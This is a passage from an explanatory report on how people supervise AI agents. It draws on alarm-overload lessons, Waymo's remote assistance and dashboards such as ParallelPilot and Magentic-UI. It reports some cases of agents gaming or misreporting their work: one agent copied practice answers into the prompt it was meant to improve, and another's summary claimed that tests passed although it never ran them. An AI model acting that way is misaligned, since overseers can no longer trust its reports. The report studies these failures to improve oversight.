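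Growth makes the problem worse. If the fleet becomes 100 times as large, independent requests keep 400 assistants busy on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A staff of 460 would then give the same protection against chance that ten gave the small fleet. But ten was two and a half times the average number needed, while 460 is only 15% above the average. An efficient large operation therefore has proportionally less in reserve when a common cause sets off many requests. A pool that serves many cities can move assistants to one that loses power, but not if a faulty software update affects every city at once.

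AI agents share many more things than cars do. Forty coding agents may depend on the same model, test server and login, and if the login expires, they can all stop within a few minutes.

### Fewer alarms, in a better order

The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that nobody needs. In its lessons from Milford Haven, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) says a plant should document the operator's response to every alarm and limit the number of alarms to what one operator can effectively monitor. An alarm that requires no response is a good candidate for removal. Sometimes a plant also needs to add an alarm, and the same list calls for a critical high-level alarm on the drum that overfilled.

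Removing an alarm is risky because a designer may not foresee the fault that would make it useful. Waymo's update carries a similar risk. The company introduced its confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and with fewer of them, more cars will cross dark intersections without human confirmation. The loss of safety depends on how good the human answers were. According to the senator's report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. An assistant with 200 cars waiting would probably make more mistakes of this kind.

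Ranking puts the most urgent calls first. Both alarm guides suggest giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority. At Milford Haven 87% had it, which is close to having no ranking at all. Waymo's triage system also ranks calls, but the San Francisco case shows that a good ranking needs information the request may not contain. A car blocking an ambulance may send exactly the same request as one blocking an empty street. In December the news about the ambulance came through the hotline, where the callers were on hold. Calls at the bottom of the list can also wait indefinitely unless their rank rises with time.

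### Grouping and suppression

Grouping replaces many alarms with one entry for their likely cause, such as "power cut, 240 cars waiting". The person can then make one decision for the whole group, and may also see problems they would miss by looking at one car at a time. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, noted that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free particular cars before others. That is hard to do if the system treats each car separately.

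A wrong grouping can hide a second fault behind the first. The storm at Milford Haven started the trouble, so most of the alarms could reasonably have been filed under "storm", but by the end the operators needed to find one closed valve. A group should contain only calls with evidence of the shared cause, such as a call from a car whose camera shows a dark signal. Being in the same district at the same time is weaker evidence, because a group based on it would hide a car that had a collision there.

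Suppression keeps some alarms off the screen altogether. The Commission criticised Three Mile Island for having no way to do this. Suppression makes sense when one event predictably triggers others. If a pump has stopped, the operator doesn't need a separate alarm for low flow in the pipe behind it. But the software that suppresses alarms relies on the same signals as the other displays. A system at Three Mile Island that inferred the relief valve's position from the command sent to it might have suppressed the alarms that pointed to a leak. Suppressed alarms should at least remain in a list that the operator can open, with a count on the main screen.

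### What an agent does while it waits

An agent has to do something while it waits for an answer. Koopman explained that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars stopped at intersections are a hazard for the city. *SARC*'s rule of treating an unanswered request as denied carries a similar risk, because a software agent that halts halfway through moving a database can leave it unusable.

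A better default takes the agent to a place where waiting does no harm. According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses its connection drives on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But a long queue does not break the connection, and in December some cars stayed at the intersection. The car could also pull over when a request goes unanswered for too long, although in gridlock there may be nowhere to do so. A software agent can do the equivalent by finishing or undoing its current step before stopping, and by asking permission before starting a step that it cannot safely leave half done.

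### Reserve staff and smaller fleets

A company can also match the number of active cars to the staff available. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If necessary, it makes fewer cars available, calls in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., almost three hours after dispatchers began calling the hotline. It told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Most reports of stopped cars came after the suspension, because ending new trips does not free cars that are already stuck.

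Reserve staff are the most obvious remedy and probably the hardest to maintain. At the end of the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for a workforce that could grow much larger in an emergency. The reserve staff would need training and certificates, and most of the time they would have nothing to do. Bainbridge worried in 1983 about operators getting out of practice, and the same could happen to reserve assistants who go months without answering a request. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them, which would give the reserve some practice. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of waiting times for unmanned aircraft, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

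Better software may shrink the reserve further. Waymo says in its letter that its cars need help less often per mile than they used to, that it expects this to continue, and that its staffing will change accordingly. If Waymo bases staffing on the everyday rate of requests, each improvement in the cars will leave fewer people on duty per car for the next blackout.

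## Dashboards built for language-model agents

A developer with several coding agents has to remember what each one is supposed to do, what it has already tried and which files it is changing, and will probably have to deal with the same agent again in ten minutes. A Waymo assistant, by contrast, can answer a car's request in seconds and then forget about the car. Designers of agent dashboards want to display some of what developers would otherwise have to remember. Microsoft Research published one such dashboard, ParallelPilot, in September 2026, along with the interviews that led to it and a controlled experiment.

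### Five habits and four signals

For *ParallelPilot*, the researchers interviewed 14 developers from their own organisation in June 2026, half of whom were PhD interns. Each developer walked through a real project that had involved several agents at once. On average, they estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several sessions running, 49% with one session and 6% without AI. Three sessions at a time was the most common setup.

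They typically started a second session because they were waiting for the first. The free time soon filled up. One developer, who ran five or six sessions, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", much like the overloaded operator in the queue model. All 14 said that keeping track of the sessions took real effort, and the researchers sorted their ways of coping into five practices:

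- Planning: developers broke large goals into smaller tasks, and often chose one to watch closely while they checked the others now and then. Nine of the 14 kept reusable instructions for their agents.
- Isolating: eleven divided the work so that agents would not edit the same files. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.
- Logging: seven kept text files of decisions and results. One developer who didn't remember what they had told an agent in another window couldn't find it again either.
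- Observing: ten arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance, although the windows were sometimes too small to show much detail. The other four gave each agent a full screen and had to switch screens to check on it.
- Triaging: developers decided which session to deal with next, often by watching for a spinner to stop.

Developers most often intervened when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error, or took much longer than expected, such as when a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes was still running after ten. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but developers were also most likely to miss them, and would return to a session to find it had been stuck for some time. Cummings and Mitchell's participants had the same trouble with unmanned aircraft, where unnoticed waiting caused most of the delay.

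An agent building the wrong feature may give none of these signals until it finishes. Yet *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that they intervene mainly when an agent departs from the intent, scope or direction of the task. The Microsoft interviewers had even mentioned such drift as an example of a possible trigger. Perhaps people watching three sessions at once see too little of each to notice it. *ParallelPilot* acknowledges that its four signals may not cover every reason to intervene.

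### The plan, the log and the cards

ParallelPilot runs beside a developer's usual tools and does not replace them. Its designers explain it through an invented developer called Amelia, who has five tasks in two projects. She pastes in the task descriptions, and a language model looks for tasks that depend on each other or would change the same file. It proposes two rounds of work:

| Task | Round | Has to wait for |
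|---|---|---|
| Fix the page numbering in a list of support tickets | 1 | Nothing |
| Improve what the portal shows when a list is empty | 1 | Nothing |
| Make a data-import tool retry after a failure | 1 | Nothing |
| Let users export the tickets as a spreadsheet file | 2 | The page numbering, because both tasks change the same file |
| Test the retries | 2 | The retry feature, because the tests check its limits |

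Amelia asks whether more agents would finish sooner. The planning assistant replies that a fourth agent would not reduce the number of rounds. Even five agents would need two rounds, because the longest chain contains two tasks. The fan-out formula leaves out this limit because it assumes a task is always ready for each agent.

The plan marks the page-numbering task with a star, because finishing it lets an agent start the export feature. Amelia can change the plan before any work begins. Each agent then works in its own copy of the project, so agents cannot overwrite each other's files. Their changes can still conflict when somebody combines the copies. The model can also miss a dependency, and the plan will then wrongly show two tasks as safe to run together.

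Once the agents start, ParallelPilot records their work in three layers. The bottom layer holds the raw events and the full conversation. A smaller language model uses these to write the second layer, a session memory of about a page that covers the decisions, progress and important events, and the third, a one-line summary for the dashboard. The software reads the agent's conversation every two seconds without interrupting the agent, so nobody has to ask for a recap.

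A developer can therefore start with one line and read further only when something looks odd. But all three layers describe what the agent did, at different lengths. Moving up a level in the DURESS hierarchy showed what purpose a pump or valve was serving, whereas here the developer mostly has to work out whether the agent's activity serves the purpose of the task.

The dashboard shows each task as a card in a grid, with a row for each agent and columns for "Done", "Running Now" and "Next". An active card shows the files the agent has touched and a one-line summary. The file list comes from recorded changes, while a model writes the summary by interpreting the log, so the list is closer to Reising's dedicated sensors and deserves more trust.

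An agent's card is blue while the agent is running. The card blinks yellow and shows a short explanation if the agent has asked a question, hit an error or been inactive for a long time. When the agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green, but it stays out of the "Done" column until the developer has checked the result. Keeping the agent's report separate from a person's confirmation avoids the mistake of the valve light at Three Mile Island.

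Groth marked his conversations in similar colours. In ParallelPilot, a language model reads the logs and decides when to change a card's colour, so the card stays blue if the model misses a problem. The experiment did not measure how often the model missed problems or raised false alarms.

### More tickets, but no more control

In August 2026, 16 Microsoft developers tried ParallelPilot on two small applications, one for dating and one for shopping. Each application came with six tickets, which are short descriptions of a feature to build. Two tickets required changes to the same file, two formed a chain in which one depended on the other, and two were independent. Participants had 20 minutes for each application, one with ParallelPilot and one without it. In both conditions they used GitHub Copilot and could open several sessions, make separate copies of the project and keep notes. The researchers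 varied the order of the conditions and which application was paired with each.

The table gives averages, except in the third row. Participants rated the last five items from 1 to 7. The final column applies the researchers' own standard, which corrects for the number of tests.

| Measure | Without | With | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
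| People who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 | Not tested |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Narrowly not |
| Felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

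An experienced user would probably gain less than the 63% rise in tickets per minute. All but one of the participants described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced with parallel agents. Those who completed all six tickets both times took 12.4 minutes with ParallelPilot and 15.9 without it, so they completed about 28% more tickets per minute with it. People who already had a workable method therefore seem to have gained less.

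The rise in the number of agents is also hard to interpret, because ParallelPilot proposes three agents by default and participants may have run about three for that reason. Their peak number of agents rose by 41%. If the average rose by a similar proportion, the extra agents could account for more than half of the gain in speed.

The experiment tested the plan, log and cards as a package, so it cannot show which part helped. Exploratory correlations from 16 people offer a few clues. People who reported larger improvements in planning and dividing the work also tended to complete more tickets. Those who reported larger improvements in monitoring tended to feel more efficient, but these improvements were not significantly correlated with the number of tickets completed.

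Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, by asking the coding agent which tasks would change the same file and which had to come first. This would shrink the measured difference between the conditions, and it suggests that some of the benefit comes from asking these questions, which people can do without a dashboard. A third condition, in which participants received only a checklist of such questions, would have shown how much of the benefit comes from the questions alone.

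#### Why control did not improve

The cards helped people notice that an agent needed their attention, but didn't show them what to do next. A developer who sees a yellow card still has to read the code, work out what went wrong and explain the correction. When the researchers asked which setup made it easier to check the output, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

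Some participants thought the dashboard had made them less familiar with the work. Two said that switching between terminals normally forced them to reconstruct what each agent was doing, which refreshed their memory. Another described "giving up my internal representation" of the work, and a fourth became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. The plant operators Bainbridge described used to arrive early to get a feel for the process. Checking terminals by hand may give developers a similar feel for their agents' work, even though it looks like wasted effort.

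This would also explain why awareness of overall progress rose so much more than awareness of individual agents. The researchers recommend making the code and evidence behind each status quick to reach. ParallelPilot already has a button that opens the agent's terminal, so the harder part is getting people to use it before an agent asks for help.

The results do not rule out an effect on control. Both ratings rose slightly, and a study of 16 people could miss a modest improvement. Twenty minutes may also have been too short for participants to redirect an agent more than once or twice.

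#### What the experiment left out

Participants rated the session logs 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness and the live dashboard 6.9. The short sessions probably made the logs seem less useful than they are, because nobody had to return to a project after a weekend, when a record of earlier decisions would matter most. After a month of real work, participants could rate the logs above the dashboard.

All the interviewees and participants worked for the company whose researchers had built the tool, and they knew which of the two setups was new. That could easily have influenced their ratings, but it is less likely to explain the difference in completed tickets. A bigger problem with studying a single company is that other companies have different rules, code and tools, and people there may coordinate their agents differently.

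The most serious gap is that participants did not have to review the code or merge the agents' changes into one working version. The researchers checked that completed tickets matched real changes in the code, but did not systematically test whether those changes were correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people missed most of the defects that the supplied checks did not catch, so the code for some of the extra tickets may have contained errors.

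ParallelPilot saved about 34 seconds per ticket for the people who finished everything in both conditions. That saving would disappear if review and merging took 35 seconds longer per ticket because people had followed the code less closely. Review and merging might also take less time, since the plan separates tasks that change the same file.

### Organising the display by agent or by goal

ParallelPilot gives each agent a row and each task a card. Other designers have gone further in one direction or the other.

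*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) organises its display by agent. Each agent has a desk in a pixel-art office, and the user starts a task by choosing an empty desk and typing an instruction. Opening a desk shows a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline of where its time went, its files and its terminal. Any subagents the agent has started appear as small figures beside the desk. The user can interrupt the agent, rewrite its task or switch the desk to a more powerful model.

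This layout makes it easy to find an agent and see what it is doing, but it is less helpful for seeing whether two agents are working against each other. Each agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that separates it from the others' work, but agents in a team can share files. The paper describes no view that compares the work at two desks, so the user would have to notice if the results conflicted.

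*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) organises the display by goal. A goal is a state that the user wants, such as a confirmed flight to San Francisco for under $400. Searching for flights and paying for one are tasks that might achieve it. The user describes a trip, and a coordinating agent divides it into goals for the flight, hotel and itinerary, which the user can correct before the work starts. The display then shows progress on each goal and hides the agents and their tasks unless the user wants to see them. This layout resembles the abstraction hierarchy more closely than a log does, because the user can move down from a purpose to the work that serves it.

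OrchVis also shows conflicts between goals. If the outbound flight arrives too late for an evening show, for example, the display highlights both goals and suggests repairs, with their likely cost and risk. Only the affected work pauses while the user decides. ParallelPilot looks for conflicts before the agents start, but mainly conflicts over files or the order of tasks. It could miss a case where two coding agents edit separate files but make incompatible assumptions about what customers want.

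To find a conflict, OrchVis needs conditions that software can check. Some are hard, meaning that the plan must meet them, and others are soft preferences. The system reports whether each goal has been achieved, and also calculates a score:

S = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

Suppose λ, the weight of the preferences, is 0.5. A trip that meets all four hard conditions but neither of two preferences scores 1. A trip that breaks one hard condition but satisfies both preferences scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, so the unacceptable trip gets the higher score. A display should therefore show broken hard conditions separately and use the score only to compare plans that break none. The system will also miss any conflict that depends on a condition nobody wrote down, such as the hour it takes to get from the airport to the theatre.

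Zhou plans to test OrchVis with users but has not yet done so. Zhao and colleagues tested AgentGUI with eight participants, who answered questions about finished runs rather than supervising a fleet. The questions covered things like how long an agent had spent on something or which files it had produced. Participants read one run in AgentGUI and another in a standard viewer for the same kind of agent. They averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% correct with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the standard viewer. One person scored 50% with the standard viewer, and without that person its average would have been about 84%.

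That is decent evidence that AgentGUI makes one agent's history easier to search. The study didn't test the office, because participants never had to decide which of several desks needed attention.

AgentGUI also has an automated manager that checks an agent's work and sends it back if something is missing. In a separate test, small models had to produce 15 files from a simulated patient's records. One check by the manager raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model, and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The test checked only that the files existed, not that their contents were right. A manager like this could reduce the number of unfinished jobs that reach a person, but it could also let through more jobs that look finished and contain errors.

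#### Progress backed by receipts

A list of agents becomes less useful when there are dozens of projects, since several agents may have worked on the same project and stopped. *Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each project one row with a progress bar. One agent writes a checklist for the project and assigns each item a share of the total. When another agent finishes some work, it files a short receipt that links the result to a checklist item and supporting files.

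In one example, test runs make up 30% of a project, and an agent has completed 17 of 30 runs. Six more runs are a fifth of the 30, so they add 6 percentage points and move the progress bar from 58.4% to 64.4%. The dark part of the bar shows progress backed by receipts, and a lighter part shows an agent's earlier estimate, so the user can see how much of the total is a guess.

Software checks that the files are in the right project and have not changed since the agent filed the receipt, but these checks don't show whether the runs were any good. The weights also affect how complete a project looks. One hardware project had passed all 30 component checks but stood at only 25%, because the agents had not finished integrating the parts and a storage problem was blocking the quality tests. A display that showed only the component checks would have made the project look complete.

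About 30 members of the researchers' lab use the system. The researchers have not yet compared it with an ordinary project table, so they have not measured whether it helps people find blocked projects sooner.

### Live monitoring and later review

Most of these dashboards update every few seconds, but people do not necessarily want to watch them. In *Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems*, Kitano, Carlson and colleagues (2026) describe using a dashboard for six weeks to oversee three research agents running at the same time. They shifted from monitoring the agents live to reviewing their work afterwards.

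One likely reason is the volume of information. *ParallelPilot* cites the deployment and notes that the volume was more than users could manage. A half-written proposal also gives a reviewer little to evaluate. After an experiment ends, the reviewer can compare the proposal, the method and the result at a convenient time.

Kitano and colleagues also separated machine faults from agent behaviour. Two runs in *AgentGUI* show why this is useful. In one, the agent ran out of disk space while installing software, then recovered. In the other, the machine worked properly, but the agent copied the answers to its practice questions into the prompt it was meant to improve. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test.

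Technical faults and bad behaviour by agents need different responses. A full disk needs more space, while an agent that copies answers needs a new instruction or closer checking. Software can usually detect a crash from an error code, but someone has to judge whether an agent has taken an improper shortcut. If one list shows both kinds of problem, frequent crashes can hide a rare case of bad behaviour, as minor alarms hid the important ones at Milford Haven. Separate lists still need links between them, because an agent's behaviour can cause a technical fault, such as when it fills the disk by saving the same data 500 times.

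For the six-week deployment, the dashboard's designers reflected on their own use instead of running a user study. They had no comparison group, and they knew the agents and the display far better than a new user would. However, the deployment lasted much longer than the 20-minute sessions in the ParallelPilot experiment, and other studies have found similar habits.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored agents live and mostly reviewed the finished work. The researchers suspected this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. That reason applies less now that agents take on longer tasks.

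They also reported two difficulties more specific to live monitoring. An agent's account of its reasoning did not always match what it did, so reading along could mislead. Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. If a correction is likely to mean starting over, a developer gains less from watching closely, although catching a mistake early still saves the agent's time.

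In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers supervise agents on their own projects and asked them to draw the process. Sheridan had treated checking the result as part of monitoring, but these developers distinguished three stages: monitoring while the agent worked, waiting while they did something else, and reviewing afterwards. Some alternated between monitoring and waiting. One developer would read for a while, leave, and stop the agent if something looked badly wrong when they returned.

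The researchers also collected excerpts from 30 online discussions among developers. Of these excerpts, 366 were about review, 74 about waiting and 73 about monitoring. The counts reflect what developers talk about, not how they spend their time, but review is a large part of the job.

A display for review may not need to stay on the screen. *Rasoi* (2026) describes a tool that draws how an agent has changed the structure of a program. Developers opened it mainly after a large change or a failed attempt to fix a bug, and did not want to watch it continuously. Of the 12 developers, 8 agreed that it was most useful at specific moments.

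A developer can review an agent's code after it is written because changes to code can usually be rejected or undone. Later review cannot prevent a vessel in a plant from overfilling or take back an email that an agent has already sent. Actions like these need a check before they happen, such as an approval request.

An agent with nothing else to do also needs its questions answered before the next review. Ye and colleagues use their display to review agents' overnight work, so an agent that asks a question at 11 p.m. may do nothing more until somebody looks at the screen in the morning. In one workspace on 3 November 2026, ten of 36 projects were blocked or waiting for a decision.

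## Checking one agent's work: three studies of activity records

A dashboard can show a supervisor which agent has finished, but to check whether the work is right, the supervisor usually has to open the agent's activity record, the log of its plans, actions and results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 participants. All participants worked for a large technology company and knew something about agents.

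The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent can browse websites, run code and work with files. Its activity record contains the planned steps, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions and a final answer. Screenshots appear beside the text, and an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot.

### Three tasks at once

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and try again. The table excludes attempts that timed out or hit technical faults.

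| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong final result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures measure how the person and the agent performed together, not how often people missed errors, because some participants noticed a problem but could not fix it.

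In the one failed pizza attempt, the record listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible on screen.

The aquarium task involved two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old visiting four times a year. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants in those attempts noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

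An example with invented prices shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the agent guesses $30 for the older child, and the younger one enters free. Four visits then cost 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) = $440, and passes that cost $300 save the family $140. If the older child's ticket actually costs $20, the visits cost $400 and the passes save only $100. The agent's arithmetic is correct, so checking it would not reveal the wrong ticket price.

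The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State and could not get resident prices. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Ticket prices also varied by day. Of the three people who spotted this, one wanted the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so stricter marking might have counted even more results as wrong. Comparing the answer with the original request would not have exposed these choices, because the request left them open.

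Participants found the record long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final result, or read further only if something in it seemed odd. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust the answer anyway.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

The second study tested three shorter displays. Its 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished answers with one of these displays on the screen and the full record beside it:

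- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification display left out the order of events. It listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

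A user can write down a requirement before the work starts. If the user wants a train ticket for Friday, for example, the search must cover Friday trains. It is harder to predict what the agent will assume, such as that a museum membership doesn't need to cover guests.

The researchers made the displays by hand and followed the agent's account, even where it was false. If the agent claimed in the record to have met a requirement, they ticked that requirement.

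| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on these | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 s | 92% | 320 s |
| Citation | 52% | 294 s | 83% | 574 s |
| Specification | 65% | 542 s | 100% | 492 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. The times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, so they are longer than a normal check would take. People spent about four minutes longer on each wrong answer with the specification than with the citations. They also consulted the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may have come from this extra work.

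The tasks were not balanced between the displays, because each display had its own three questions. One flowchart question asked for a link to the dog genome files that were current in May 2020, which most people would struggle to judge on any display. The answer to one specification question was that no gym near a New York park offered classes before 7 a.m., which a sceptical person might doubt without any help. The scoring also differed, because a reply of too little information counted as correct for both wrong answers in the citation display but for only one in each of the others. The three displays could easily rank differently in a balanced test.

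On average, participants liked the specification best and Magentic-UI's full record least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full record ranked first on average because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One thought they "could follow a similar process as it did". But an agent can have a sensible plan and still fail at one step. The plan "find the ticket prices, multiply by four, compare with the passes" fits both the aquarium attempt with the guessed price and a correct attempt, so a flowchart at that level of detail would not distinguish them.

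Evidence can mislead in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because it came with supporting screenshots, and some did not open all the screenshots. Highlighting a price can show where the agent got the number, but it cannot reveal a better source the agent never visited.

The summaries that agents write of their own work have the same weakness. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing summaries with their logs in 5,115 real sessions. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this is ordinary brevity, since the median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims. Claims with no action behind them are a more serious problem. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had searched the test files and never run them. The researchers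 checked by hand 99 of the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and found support in the log for 36.

They also examined whether summaries drift back towards the agent's original plan. They reduced each plan, log and summary to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running, and calculated

index = (share of the summary that matches the plan, in order) − (share that matches the log, in order)

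Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It never runs the tests, but its summary describes all three steps. All of the summary matches the plan, but only two-thirds of it matches the log, so the index is 1/3. Across 2,327 sessions, the index rose as agents departed further from their plans.

The formula itself causes part of that rise. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the summary shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index cannot be above zero. The result is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it appears. The missing test run is a clearer warning, because a supervisor who compared the summary with the plan would find that they agreed.

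### What requirements and assumptions add

A requirement gives reviewers something specific to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people made only generic extra checks in 23 of the 71 cases with a silent defect. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, ran that test, and found the defect.

A list of assumptions shows the choices that the user's request left open. An entry such as "youth price not found, estimated at $30" takes a few seconds to read. Asking the user about every such choice would overburden them with interruptions, as repeated approval requests do. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other displays conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

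But people got lost when the display left out the process altogether. One participant described the specification's context as "very torn apart". People use the order of steps to find errors, because an early mistake casts doubt on everything that depends on it. A plain list of requirements can't show that four ticked items depend on the same faulty search. The DURESS hierarchy avoided this problem by linking each purpose to the parts of the plant that served it, whereas users of the specification had to work out similar links from the full record.

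### The combined interface

For the third study, the researchers put the specification and the full record on one screen. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an icon beside a requirement or assumption opened the relevant screenshot and scrolled to the highlighted passage in the log. The researchers again made these additions by hand, based on the agent's account.

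Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. They then rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
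| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. People recognised wrong answers 41.2 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds. Dividing gives −0.67, which becomes −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, regardless of sign.

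Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

The change in confidence could matter more to a supervisor. With the ordinary display, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so rechecking the answers they felt least sure about would have been a sensible way to find mistakes. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases, so low confidence was no longer a useful sign of a mistake.

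Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. A tick based on the agent's account has the same flaw as the valve light at Three Mile Island. Participants also tended to check what was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. After several such checks succeeded, a person could feel thorough without having tested the doubtful step.

The links did bring people back to the full record. All 12 participants used its text at some point, compared with half in the second study. Most ignored the screen's short summary of the agent's path, and several found the screen overwhelming and hard to learn.

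### How little 12 people can settle

The confidence interval for the time saving runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with anything from a very large saving to the new interface being slightly slower. Of the nine reported intervals, only the one for misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The intervals also treat the judgements as independent, although the same person often made several.

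The interface may still affect how often people find errors, despite the tie at 13 out of 24. With so few judgements, the true difference could be as large as about 28 percentage points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 73% to 77%, a study would need roughly 1,700 independent judgements with each interface. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the interfaces.

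*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), another small study, found a similar pattern. It tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's filters in place. Fourteen people checked eight answers each. With the tool, their average time on the tasks they got right fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

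In the same work, only about a quarter of the steps in 96 activity records mattered for checking the answer, so a good selection could save a lot of reading. The tool chose pages automatically and found 86% of the relevant ones, but missed the rest.

A larger study, *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), did find an improvement in accuracy. In it, 92 students checked answers with and without the supporting evidence highlighted on the web page. With highlighting, correct judgements rose from 65% to 77%, a statistically significant gain. For wrong answers, the rate rose from 60% to 70%, so students still missed three in ten. Highlighting cut the time spent on right answers from 82 to 71 seconds but did not reduce it for wrong ones.

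Better evidence displays can therefore probably help people find errors, and the smaller studies probably could not measure the gain reliably. Average review time is a poor measure of it, because when most answers are right, the average can fall a good deal without anyone finding errors faster. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues tested a different task. Its participants looked up facts in a record, with hints about where to find them, while someone checking an answer has to work out which fact is missing.

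### Many records to check

Suppose a supervisor has to check 30 finished answers, six of which are wrong. At the average speeds in the third study, checking them all would take about 1 hour 56 minutes with the ordinary display and 1 hour 51 minutes with the new interface. If the supervisor recognised wrong answers at the same rate as the participants, they would miss about three of the six with either display, but would probably feel more confident about those three with the new interface.

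The answers in that study came from GPT-5, and newer agents would probably get more of the questions right. The supervisor would then have fewer errors to find, but would be more likely to become complacent.

Software can do some of the checking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about results when the log contains no action that verified them. "All tests pass" would be marked unless the log showed a test run and its result. A program can apply that rule to all 30 records, leaving the supervisor more time for judgements such as whether a source is good enough.

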